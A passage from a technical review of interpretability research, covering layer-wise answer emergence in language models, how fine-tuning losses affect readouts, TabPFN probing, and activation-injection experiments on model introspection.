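To test whether fine-tuning moves the layer, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for Qwen and Llama, separately on each dataset. Each run made one pass through 8,000 to 10,000 questions in batches of 64, or 125 to about 156 updates. They then repeated the measurement on their test questions. "Late gain" in the table is the final accuracy minus the disputed middle figure, in percentage points.

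| Model and dataset | Layer: original, fine-tuned | Final accuracy: original, fine-tuned | Late gain: original, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 18, 18 | 80%, 86% | 17, 26 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 18, 18 | 59%, 65% | 14, 25 |
| Llama, QASC | 18, 18 | 74%, 77% | 15, 16 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 23, 18 | 32%, 40% | −9, 9 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25, 25 | 86%, 86% | −1, 0 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 25, 25 | 61%, 69% | 3, 4 |
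| Qwen, QASC | 25, 25 | 72%, 80% | 2, 1 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 25, 25 | 41%, 42% | 1, −3 |

The layer stayed the same after fine-tuning in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from layer 23 to layer 18, the same layer as on Llama's other datasets. The original model's readout on SuperGPQA was unusual, because accuracy fell from 41 per cent to 32 per cent by the last layer. When no step in a curve stands out, a few questions can change which step is steepest, so this move may well be due to chance in the sample.

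Fine-tuning did change the profile across depth. For Llama, the middle figure hardly changed, going from 63 to 60 per cent on CommonsenseQA, from 45 to 40 on MMLU-Pro and from 59 to 61 on QASC, but final accuracy rose on all three. The late gain grew by 9 points on CommonsenseQA, 11 on MMLU-Pro and one on QASC, where one point is a single question. It also grew on SuperGPQA, although the two values there start from different layers. On MMLU-Pro, more than half of the fine-tuned Llama's total improvement over the early layers comes after its hard decision layer. For Qwen, by contrast, the middle figure rose by 7 points on MMLU-Pro and 9 on QASC, about as much as final accuracy. With 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the models suggests that fine-tuning can improve the answer before or after the steepest step without moving the step to another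 layer.

The fine-tuning was also a weak test of whether the decision layer moves. Both models could already answer multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen on CommonsenseQA and SuperGPQA the training changed final accuracy by at most one point, so there was little reason for the layer to move. All the fine-tuning used the same kind of task, a question followed by one label token, so the study doesn't show what a different objective would do. It also doesn't justify the paper's description of the layer as an intrinsic property of the architecture. Llama and Mistral both have 32 layers, but their hard decision layers are 18 and 20. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require at least an untrained model, which the study did not include.

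*Sophon* (2026) reports using LoRA to fine-tune four vision-language models on a task they could not yet do, answering questions about spatial direction, such as left versus right. Before training, the readout picked the correct direction 48 to 51 per cent of the time at every layer, so there was no emergence layer to move. After training, the gap between the correct direction and its opposite grew late in the stack and reached between 1.8 and 6.7 at the last layer. Accuracy in choosing between the two rose to 92 to 98 per cent in three of the models, but training damaged one axis of movement in the fourth. In three models, the same contrast emerged regardless of where in the stack the LoRA additions were placed. This is some evidence that the rest of the model constrains where an answer becomes readable, even when fine-tuning has created the ability to answer.

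### The labels affect the depth

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also changed the option labels while keeping the QASC questions the same. At the hard decision layer, Qwen's readout accuracy was within 2 points of its final accuracy with letters or Arabic numerals. With Roman numerals, it was only 57 per cent at that layer but rose to 77 per cent by the end, compared with a final accuracy of 72 per cent with letters. Llama's accuracy rose after its hard decision layer by 3 points with Arabic numerals, 15 with letters and 17 with Roman numerals.

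The steepest step stayed at the same layer under all three kinds of label, but the late gain differed. The questions had the same content throughout, so this difference must have something to do with the labels. The authors suspect that exam questions in the training data mostly use letters and Arabic numerals. If so, part of what looks like a late decision reflects how much training the model has had in turning a choice into a particular token.

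Wiegreffe and colleagues found a more extreme version of this. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B first raised the logits of A, B, C and D, which were not among the options, then switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X at layer 29 of 32. A readout restricted to those four letters would not show the earlier rise in A, B, C and D.

They also used activation patching to test causally where the model makes its choice. They ran the same question twice with the correct option under different letters, then copied the vector at the last position from one run into the other, one layer at a time. With ordinary letters, layer 24 was key in determining which letter Olmo gave, but the logit of that letter rose most at layers 26 and 29, two to five layers later. The researchers suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn the stored choice into a higher score for the letter. If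 Llama and Qwen have a similar delay, they make the choice before layers 18 and 25, respectively.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the hard decision layer so far. Several studies from 2026 find related changes at comparable depths, though with other methods and tasks:

- *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) exchanged vectors at the last position between prompts that a multimodal model answered correctly and matched prompts that it got wrong. On average, a vector from the correct run fully repaired the answer from about 60 per cent of the depth on, and a vector from the wrong run began to spoil correct answers at about 64 per cent.
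- *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) used patching on questions with an outdated and a current answer. Patching rarely flipped the answer below about 60 per cent of the depth. In Mistral, its effect stayed within 0.05 of the maximum over 14 layers, from 18 to 31.
- *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) looked for the depth at which a single direction best separates correct from incorrect answers. In Llama 3.1 8B it was about 65 per cent. The search only began at 60 per cent, so it could not have found an early peak.

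These results make it plausible that something important for the answer happens a little past the middle of many models, but they offer less support for the claim that models settle on an answer at a single layer. The paper on outdated answers attributes Mistral's long plateau to a computation spread over the upper half of the model. But the plateau could also appear if the model settles on its answer at the first of those layers and carries it forward unchanged, because copying the vector at any later layer would then transfer the answer too.

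### Gradual refinement and ordered saturation

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe multiple-choice answering as having two phases. They applied a tuned lens to four models without instruction tuning (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) and ranked the answer tokens against the whole vocabulary. The allowed answers climbed from far down the ranking to the top few places, usually within the first half of the model, then competed with one another in the remaining layers. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

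Changes in which letter has the best mean rank are weak evidence against a hard decision on any single question, because the curves average over many questions and each letter is the right answer to only some of them. Suppose a model had firmly chosen A, B, C and D on a quarter of the questions each, and ranked the other letters randomly. Each letter would then have a mean rank of about 2.5, and tiny fluctuations would decide which one led. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal avoid this problem by following the letter that the model eventually chooses on each question.

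Patching supports the first phase of this account. Gupta and colleagues copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question into an MMLU question. When they copied it at early layers, the model still replied with a letter. When they copied it past a certain depth, the model replied "positive" or "negative" to the MMLU question. The vector at that depth determines which set of answers the model will use, but the experiment does not show when the model chooses among them. For three models, the first layer at which the allowed answers filled the top places in the tuned lens readout predicted this depth well. This method failed for Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which was not an option, ranked near the top and some letters appeared first in lower case. The hard decision layer study counts only the exact capital letters, so it has the same weakness, as its authors acknowledge.

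The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. A readout restricted to the answer letters cannot show those letters rising in rank against the rest of the vocabulary. All four hard decision layers are in the second half of their models, where Gupta and colleagues place the competition between options. That competition may end much faster in Qwen than in Llama.

Lioubashevski and colleagues had earlier argued against gradual refinement on other grounds. They recorded the layer at which each of the top five places in the token ranking became fixed. In GPT2-XL, on 60,000 tokens of news text, the places tended to settle in order, from first to fifth. They propose that the model works on one place at a time and switches discretely to the next. A classifier given only a layer's vector identified which place the model was supposedly working on 91 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent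 by chance.

Places tend to settle in the predicted order, but there are many exceptions. The measure used was a strict version of Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and counts two places that settle at the same layer as a disagreement. GPT2-XL scored 0.187, meaning about 59 per cent of pairs of places were in the predicted order. A GPT2-XL with random weights scored 0.082, or about 54 per cent, and the shuffled sequences used as a baseline scored lower still. The untrained model has learned nothing about language, yet it also scored above the baseline, so this order alone isn't evidence of a learned way of deciding.

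Random updates might produce some of this order without any switch. If the upper end of the logit distribution falls off exponentially, the expected gap between place k and the next is proportional to 1/k. On average, the gap below first place is then twice the gap below second and four times the gap below fourth. Later layers that add small, unrelated amounts to each logit would keep reordering the closely spaced lower places long after first place had settled. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also found that the top answer was more stable than the other options after the hard decision layer, which fits either explanation equally well.

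The main causal evidence for the switch comes from an injection experiment. Lioubashevski and colleagues took pairs of positions in a text at which GPT2-XL predicted the same next token but settled on it at least ten layers apart. They copied a vector from the position that settled early into the next layer at the position that settled late. The late position usually settled at once if the vector came from the layer where the early position settled or a later one, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer. The researchers compare the result to a step function and take it as evidence of a discrete transition.

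Much of that step follows from how they define settling. At its original position, a vector from the settling layer already ranks the final token first, and the token stays first in every later layer. A vector from several layers earlier needs more updates before the token leads permanently. If the layers process the copied vector much as they processed the original, a vector from the settling layer will settle immediately and an earlier one will settle later, even if the token's logit has been growing by the same small amount at every layer. To distinguish a switch from steady growth, the experiment would have to record how far the token leads after each injection, as well as whether it leads.

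## Does the training objective change the layer at which the answer appears?

Fine-tuning left the hard decision layer in place in seven of eight cases, but all eight used the same loss, cross-entropy on an answer letter. Other losses shape the output differently, and some do little to train a model to rank the correct answer token first at any layer. It is still unclear whether they also change the depth at which an answer forms. None of the studies in this section trained the same model on the same inputs with several losses and then compared the layers at which the answer emerged. The evidence comes from the mathematics of the losses and from experiments that measured something slightly different.

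### How a loss acts on the layers

Training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For cross-entropy on the correct token y, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of any token v is

∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − 1[v = y]

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the correct logit, with a force of 1 − p(y), and lowering each rival in proportion to its probability. With two possible answers, the force is 0.57 at a margin of −0.3 and 0.02 at a margin of 4.1. It shrinks but never reaches zero, so cross-entropy always favours a larger margin.

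Because the residual stream is a running total, a vector that layer 10 adds changes the final total as much as the same vector from layer 30, provided the layers in between don't respond to it. Usually they do respond, and much of an early layer's influence comes from how later layers process its output. Only the output step follows the last layer, so that layer can lower the loss only by moving the total along directions that the output step uses. The objective therefore probably has its most direct effect on the last few layers, even though the loss doesn't specify a depth.

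Now replace the unembedding with a small output layer that maps the final normalised vector h to a number, ŷ = w·h + b, and train on squared error. The slope becomes

∂L/∂h = 2(ŷ − y) w

Every example pushes the vector along the same direction w, forwards if the estimate is too low and backwards if it is too high, and the push stops when the estimate is exact. The logits of the digit tokens may change only as a side effect. A late or missing emergence layer in such a model could simply mean that training never required the answer to appear in those logits.

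### Predictions of 4 and 9 for a true 5

A model can also learn from squared error while keeping its digit tokens. Its prediction is the average digit weighted by the model's probabilities, ŷ = Σ k·p(k). *Regress, Don’t Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2024) adds a number token loss to cross-entropy, and one version of that loss is the squared error of ŷ. Another version is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns the predicted distribution into the correct one. If the correct answer is a single digit y, this equals Σ p(k)·|k − y|.

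Suppose the true value is 5 and a model gives "5" a probability of 0.1. The other 0.9 is either all on "4" or all on "9".

| Loss | 0.9 on "4" | 0.9 on "9" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Squared error of the average digit | 0.81 | 12.96 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Cross-entropy is the same in both cases, but the squared error is 16 times larger for "9" because the average digit is 8.6 there and 4.1 in the other case.

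It's tempting to conclude that squared error would bring out the correct token more strongly. It need not. The slope of the squared error with respect to each digit's logit is

∂L/∂z(k) = 2(ŷ − y)·p(k)·(k − ŷ)

In this example, the true digit is again 5, and the model spreads its probability over "4", "5" and "6", giving an average digit of 4.6. The last three columns show how strongly each loss pushes each logit up (+) or down (−).

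| Token | Probability | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| "5" | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| "6" | 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.22 | −0.04 |

Squared error pushes "6" up more than three times as hard as "5", because the average is too low and "6" raises it faster. The loss reaches zero if the probabilities of "4", "5" and "6" become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. But "5" then has the lowest logit of the three and an answer margin of −0.69, so it has no last-change emergence layer.

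Zausinger and colleagues give a starker example of the same problem, in which the true digit is 4 and the model puts half the probability on "0" and half on "8". They consider such cases rare, because softmax exaggerates differences between logits, and they keep cross-entropy in the total loss partly to correct them. The Wasserstein version has no such false minimum. It falls as probability moves closer to the right digit and reaches zero only when all the probability is on that digit.

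In *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe RAFT, which trains on the squared error alone and so makes the issue more pressing. They prove that the average can reach the best prediction if the candidate numbers include the smallest and largest possible targets. For star ratings, a model could express 3.7 by putting a probability of 0.325 on "1" and 0.675 on "5". *RELISH* (2026), which later compared regression methods, found that models trained with RAFT produced continuous values and predicted well, even with only a few candidate numbers.

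As a result, the correct token might emerge normally for extreme ratings but never for middling ones, even if the model estimates both equally well. If the digits hold all the probability, an average of exactly 5 stars requires all of it to be on "5", while an average of 3 can come from many different mixtures. Plotting the average digit at each layer would avoid this problem. Adding cross-entropy back in, as in the version of RAFT that *REAL* (2026) describes, should also reduce it, because cross-entropy directly trains the model to put probability on the correct digit.

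Another approach, Gaussian label smoothing, keeps cross-entropy but changes its target, putting most of the probability on the correct digit and some on its neighbours, in proportion to exp(−(k − y)²/2σ²). *DEL* (2026) describes a related method, DIST²Loss, which also compares the predicted digits with a target distribution. With Gaussian smoothing, the ideal margin between the correct digit and its neighbour is finite, at 1/(2σ²). Zausinger and colleagues got their best results from this method with σ = 0.5, which gives an ideal margin of 2. A researcher who defined emergence as a margin of at least 3 would find no emergence layer in a model trained perfectly on these smoothed labels, whereas a model trained on ordinary labels could reach that margin early.

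### What regression-like training does to the output

The most useful comparison of objectives so far is by Lukasik and colleagues, who fine-tuned two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 on the same datasets with different losses. One task was to predict the star rating of an Amazon review, with 10,000 reviews for training and 1,500 for testing. The figures below are root mean squared errors (RMSE) in stars for reviews of wireless products, so lower is better.

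| Training | Prediction | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Most likely number | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cross-entropy | Most likely number | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Cross-entropy | Average of predicted numbers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Squared error | Separate numerical output | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Squared error (RAFT) | Average digit | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The gap between cross-entropy and squared error is large, but its size is a little uncertain because elsewhere in the paper the 2B model trained with cross-entropy has a different error, 0.83, on the same product category. RAFT's lead over the separate numerical output is much smaller.

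That lead depended on pretraining. When the researchers trained the 2B model from random weights, RAFT's error was 1.85, the separate output's was 0.94, and cross-entropy training diverged. They argue that RAFT does well because it starts from the number predictions the pretrained model already makes. If so, RAFT probably keeps using the existing digit directions, and a logit lens on the digits would remain meaningful. But this is a guess about the inside of the model based on its final error, and the paper doesn't test it.

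The lens can also be applied to some separate numerical outputs. In one version, which scored 0.51 and 0.46 on these reviews, the prediction is the logit of a single special token plus a learned constant. Applying the lens to that token would give an estimate of the rating in stars at every layer, without having to check which digit has the highest logit.

Zausinger and colleagues tested their loss on T5 and several other models. In predicting how funny people found a joke, T5-small had an RMSE of 2.01 with cross-entropy alone, 1.81 with the Wasserstein loss added and 1.82 with a regression head. Most of this gain required a tokeniser that splits numbers into single digits. With T5's standard tokeniser, adding the Wasserstein loss only reduced the error to 1.97. A study would therefore have to keep the tokeniser fixed to attribute a change in emergence layer to the loss.

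The number token loss also improved exact answers. On a large set of mathematics questions, accuracy on new questions of the types seen in training was 64 per cent with cross-entropy alone, 72 per cent with squared error added and 75 per cent with the Wasserstein loss added. In multiplication problems, the models concentrated more of their probability on the correct digit. So squared error combined with cross-entropy doesn't seem to produce the spread-out solutions that it permits in theory.

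Neither paper's main experiments include a layer-by-layer readout. A sharper output distribution could come from an answer that forms earlier, from a larger margin for the same answer in the last two layers, or from both.

### Graded estimates from cross-entropy

Since cross-entropy ignores the distance between labels, it may seem to train discrete decisions. That depends on the labels. Suppose a review expresses an opinion worth q stars, and reviewers who hold that opinion choose the rating k with probability proportional to exp(−(k − q)²/2s²). With enough data, cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces these probabilities. The difference between the logits of "5" and "4" is then

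z("5") − z("4") = (q − 4.5) / s²

which rises in a straight line with q. This is the sloping band that a graded estimate should produce, and the loss never measured a distance. The information about distance came from the reviewers, who confuse 4 with 5 more often than 1 with 5. For the packing lists, by contrast, the labels are exact. Cross-entropy then favours an ever larger margin at 51 kilograms as well as at 90, and if the two margins differ after training, this reflects how hard the lists are for the model.

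The Gemma-2 results partly fit this picture. Lukasik and colleagues trained models with cross-entropy and compared two ways of getting a number from them, the most likely number and the average. The average had the lower error in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model size, in one case by a wide margin (0.88 against 1.16 stars on music reviews with the 2B model), so the probabilities of the less likely numbers carried useful information. But averaging also helps a model that makes discrete guesses and spreads its probability more widely when those guesses are less reliable, because the average then lies closer to the middle. The result therefore doesn't show that the model estimates a magnitude.

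Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, defend cross-entropy as a way to train regression models. They attach a small transformer to a vector of features and train it to write out a number one token at a time. In binary, the first token identifies the half of the range containing the number, the second narrows it to a quarter, and so on. They report that this works as well as an ordinary numerical output on standard regression tasks, and that it can represent the whole distribution of possible values.

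Their theory gives the expected error of such a distribution. With N examples and k binary tokens, it is approximately

(2^(−2k) / 12) · ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k / N

where f is the true density. Each extra token cuts the first term to a quarter, because the bins become narrower, and doubles the second, because fewer examples fall into each. In a test with 16,384 examples the best length was about 5 tokens, or 32 bins. When they used only 1,024 examples and more than 9 tokens, the decoder did better than the formula, while a plain histogram with one output per bin did not. Song and Bahri suggest that the decoder may have a bias towards smooth distributions. If that is right, a model can learn that neighbouring numbers belong together without any help from the loss.

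Writing numbers as token sequences also makes emergence layers harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values 0.51 and 0.99 share their first binary token, while 0.49 has a different one. A readout at the first answer position would look categorical even if the model represented the exact magnitude, because the finer information is only needed at later positions. The same problem occurs in decimal notation, where 5.1 and 5.9 share their first digit. An experiment on magnitude should therefore use single-token answers or take readouts at every digit.

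Older work also suggests an overlap between predicting categories and estimating quantities. Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan (2023), in *Estimating Numbers without Regression*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to fill in missing numbers in text. In financial news, it predicted the right order of magnitude 74 per cent of the time with one token per power of ten, 75 per cent with a more complex output that produced continuous values, and 64 per cent with ordinary text tokens. On exact arithmetic, *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) argues that a transformer trained to predict the next token learns a regression on internal values and then converts the result to tokens. An objective that looks like classification is therefore compatible with a graded computation in the middle layers.

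### A new head and an old readout

The effect of changing the output layer shows up in a study of multiple-choice questions. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes with LoRA. One task was HellaSwag, in which the model has to choose the most plausible of four endings for a short description. They compared three kinds of training:

- With a classification head, the model reads each ending separately. A new output layer gives each one a score, and cross-entropy pushes the correct ending's score above the other three.
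- With label generation, the model sees all four endings in one prompt and learns to output the correct letter.
- With continuation training, the model learns to predict the text of the correct ending and never sees the wrong ones.

With the classification head, Qwen3-1.7B chose the right ending 90.81 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent. When Sood and Savelka used the original language-model head of the same fine-tuned model instead, accuracy fell to 59.15 per cent.

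Most of the drop to 59.15 per cent seems to come from the scoring rule, rather than from the new head moving the answer to a place where it can't be decoded by the old head. The rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each ending, adjusted for length, instead of comparing answer letters. The model trained to output letters kept its original head throughout, but its score fell by nearly the same amount under this rule, from 89.33 to 59.59 per cent. Even continuation training, which targets the text of the endings directly, reached only 66.75 per cent.

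Classification training probably left the original language-model head better at ranking endings than before, but still far behind the new head. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 44.58 per cent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the endings, though they may have adjusted for length differently.

A lens on the answer letters would be even less suitable for this model, because its input contains no letters to choose between. The natural readout would apply the new scoring vector w at every layer and compare the four endings:

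s_ℓ = w · norm(h_ℓ)

Geometry also gives a reason to use w. Qwen3-0.6B's vectors have 1,024 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.03. If w pointed in a random direction and training moved the final vector 10 units along it, the vector's component along the difference between two token rows would change by only about 0.3. Training can bring w closer to existing token directions, but the loss doesn't require it.

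Sood and Savelka's conditions differ in more than the objective, although they write that it is the only difference. The classification head reads one ending at a time, while label generation reads all four together. Continuation training has the same input format as the classification head but leaves out the wrong endings. A difference in emergence layer between any two of these models could therefore come from the input or the training data rather than the loss. Larger models would allow a cleaner comparison of depth than small ones, because the two main methods reached nearly the same accuracy in them (95.62 and 95.51 per cent on HellaSwag at 8B).

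### An earlier answer with the same kind of head

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, measured an emergence layer before and after fine-tuning ViT-B/16, a transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 images with added blur or noise, at three levels of severity, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They call this adversarial training, although the blur and noise were not designed to fool the model. Training on blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 65 per cent to between 73 and 75 per cent.

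The researchers applied the model's classifier at each layer to the vector from which it normally makes its prediction, and recorded the first layer at which the correct class scored highest. On average, this layer came earlier after fine-tuning, and the shift was larger for blur than for noise.

This rule takes the first layer at which the correct class leads, but with 1,000 classes, chance leads are unlikely to make that layer too early. Even if each of the model's 12 layers picked a class at random, the correct class would lead at least once for only about 1.2 per cent of images. The average includes only images for which the correct class leads at some layer. Fine-tuning probably added harder images to that group, which would raise the average, so the real shift may be larger than the reported one.

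The reason the layer moved is less clear. Gao and colleagues changed the training images but kept the task of naming the class, so their result doesn't compare training objectives. They also don't mention freezing the classifier, so part of the shift could come from changes in the classifier. Applying the old classifier to the new model's vectors, and vice versa, would show how large that part is.

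The result shows that fine-tuning can move the first-lead layer. The multiple-choice study found a nearly fixed layer, but it measured where an average curve changes most steeply. The two findings may not conflict, because many individual answers could start to lead earlier without shifting the steepest part of that curve.

### A readable number before the output shows it

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* describes its training on millions of synthetic datasets. A user supplies rows with known answers and one or more rows without, and the model fills in the missing values with no further training. Its answers can be numbers, so researchers can use it to study how a quantity develops across layers.

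Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, tested version 2 of TabPFN on tables based on simple formulas, such as z = a·b + c. A linear probe on the vector for the missing answer recovered z very accurately from layer 5, but the logit lens converged on the true answer only around layer 8. They conclude that the model computes the answer early and takes several more layers to convert it into the form the output step needs.

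To judge that gap, one has to know what the output step produces. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar describe it as a single number. Other papers describe something more elaborate. According to *Multitask-Informed Prior for In-Context Learning on Tabular Data* (2026), TabPFN divides the range of possible answers into bins and gives each bin a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities q, and the prediction is the average of the bin centres c:

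ŷ = Σ_k c_k · q_k

The training loss is cross-entropy between these probabilities and a target distribution over the bins. Song and Bahri also describe TabPFN's output as a histogram. *PFNs4BO* (2023), which uses an earlier model of the same family, explains that the model's developers made the bins equally likely in the training data and gave the two outermost bins unbounded tails. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) reports binned outputs for the newer TabPFN-2.5 too. The "single number" is therefore probably the average that users see after the last step.

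With binned outputs, the lens can lag behind the probe even if the later layers add no information. Imagine five bins with centres 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and final logits of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The prediction is 8.7. If an earlier layer has the same pattern of logits at a smaller scale, the averages are as follows:

| Size of the logits relative to the last layer | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.8 |
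| 25% | 6.8 |
| 100% | 8.7 |

If the answer grew larger from layer to layer, the lens would show the prediction moving gradually from the middle of the range towards its final value. A linear probe could recover the answer as well at 10 per cent of its final size as at full size, provided the scale is the same for every row of the table, because the probe learns to multiply by the right factor. Between layers 5 and 8, TabPFN might be rotating the answer into a new direction, making it larger, or both.

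The probe's success at layer 5 also may not mean that the model had computed the sum by then. The researchers could recover a, b, c and the product a·b from the same answer vector, starting at about layer 5 too. If a vector contains both a·b and c in linear form, a linear probe can add them itself. Replacing the vector at layer 5 with one from a row that has a different sum would be a better test, but only if it also controlled for the inputs that the vector carries.

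Gupta, Sethi and Kumar's result is a reason for caution when comparing training objectives, although TabPFN isn't a language model and they didn't compare it with a version trained on another loss. If the answer appeared at layer 5 in one fine-tuned model and at layer 8 in another, both models could have computed it at the same layer and differed only in how many more layers they took to convert it into the form of the output.

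### The missing comparison

The Gemma-2 experiments of Lukasik and colleagues come closest to isolating how the objective affects the layer at which the answer appears. They hold the model and the reviews fixed while changing the loss, but they don't include a readout at each layer. Some of the objectives don't train the digit tokens directly, so that readout would have to include both the output each model uses and a common one, such as a linear probe for the star rating. The unembedding would also need to stay fixed, because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens, and training it would change the input embeddings too.

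The loss proposed by Zausinger and colleagues allows the objective to be varied gradually. It can include a factor that compresses the distances between numbers. At the lowest setting, all wrong digits count as equally far away, so the loss is effectively cross-entropy. On multiplication problems with GPT-2 Large, an intermediate setting gave an error between those of the two extremes. If the emergence layer also shifted step by step with this factor, for the same questions and output tokens, that would be much stronger evidence that the objective affects the layer than a difference between two models with different heads.

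## What do models report about the place and strength of an injected disturbance?

The packing lists have a practical drawback. To plot a model's answers against a magnitude, a researcher should vary the magnitude and nothing else, but a list that weighs 90 kilograms contains different digits from one that weighs 51. Injection avoids this, because the text stays the same. While the model reads a sentence, the researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at each of the sentence's tokens:

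h ← h + α·v

Here v has length 1 and α is the injection strength. The model then answers either a categorical question (which sentence did the researcher disturb?) or a comparative one (which of two sentences received the stronger injection?), so the same kind of disturbance can test reports of both place and strength.

Most of these experiments inject concept vectors. To make one for "Trumpets", researchers take the vector that the model produces for the word and subtract the average for a set of unrelated words. They add the result at the injection layer, then inspect the answer logits at the readout layer. A model can form its answer at late layers even if it responds only to injections at early ones, so a result about one kind of layer doesn't carry over to the other.

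Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured a typical residual-stream length of about 2.46 after layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An injection of strength 5 at that layer, which works well in the experiments below, therefore adds a vector about twice as long as the one already there.

### Did anything happen?

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that large Claude models could sometimes detect and name an injected concept. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested detection in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model with 32 layers. They injected concept vectors at one of eight layers with strengths from 1 to 5, asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, and recorded the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". Without an injection, this difference was −3.96, a clear preference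 for "NO". They counted a detection whenever an injection raised the difference above that baseline. By this rule, the model detected 97.3 per cent of injections at layer 0 and strength 5.

They then made the same injections but asked factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0 and strength 5, the difference rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual ones. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999. They also differed by only 0.01 logits on average, which is stronger evidence because two quantities can correlate perfectly while one is twice the other. The injection pushed the model towards "YES" whatever the question was. In signal detection terms, it moved the criterion and left sensitivity unchanged. It probably didn't change most of the model's answers,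 since −3.96 + 3.19 is still below zero.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same authors, gives the same correlation and draws the same conclusion in the main text. An appendix concludes the opposite, that the "Yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection. The appendix's conclusion can't be right if the control questions produce the same shift. But the confound may be limited to some models and disturbances. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 similar control questions and found no increase in affirmative answers.

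### Which sentence?

Asking a question that can't be answered yes or no avoids this problem. In the LessWrong post *Introspection via localization*, Godet (2025) showed models five numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and supplied the start of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". The model's next token is its answer. Godet injected the same vector into each of the five sentences in turn, so a model that always answers "1" scores 20 per cent, which is chance. Gemma-3-27B was right in 98 per cent of 50 attempts when the vector was injected at layer 18 of 62.

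Hahami and colleagues extended the test to ten sentences, where chance is 10 per cent. With an injection strength of 5, Llama-3.1-8B reached 88 per cent at layer 2 and 76 per cent at layer 3. With a strength of 8, it reached 65 per cent at layer 4. For injections at layer 11 or later, accuracy was at or below chance.

An injection could also make a sentence stand out so much that the model names it whatever the question. When Godet asked "Which sentence do you prefer?" instead, accuracy fell to chance. But a reader who ran controls on Qwen 2.5 14B found that the model picked the disturbed sentence at least as often when asked about abstractness as when asked about an injected thought. The concept vectors came from pairs of specific and general words, such as "dog" and "animal", so they may make a sentence seem more abstract. This finding weakens Godet's claim that only introspection can produce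 high accuracy on the task. It matters less for whether an answer is discrete or graded, because information about the sentence's place reaches the answer either way.

That information can also be present when the model fails to report it. Rubin and colleagues ran a nine-sentence version on OLMo 3 32B at several stages of training. They injected vectors four times as long as a typical residual-stream vector and compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe at readout layer 24, on the last token of the prompt.

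| Checkpoint | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

At the early checkpoint, the probe found the disturbed sentence almost every time, while the model's own answers were near chance (11.1 per cent). Even in the untrained network, some of the information reached the last token, because attention passes a large disturbance on. In the released model, moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 cut the model's accuracy by more than half but left the probe's at 83 per cent. A low model score at one injection layer therefore doesn't show that the information about place is gone, although the model may not use what the probe picks up.

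### Which injection is stronger?

For the comparative question, Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two sentences, injected the same concept vector into both at different strengths, and asked which sentence had the stronger injection. They repeated the question with the strengths swapped and subtracted the model's preference for "1" or "2" measured without any injection. At injection layer 3, accuracy was 83 per cent for strengths 3 and 7 and 73 per cent for strengths 2 and 6, where chance is 50 per cent. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47 per cent.

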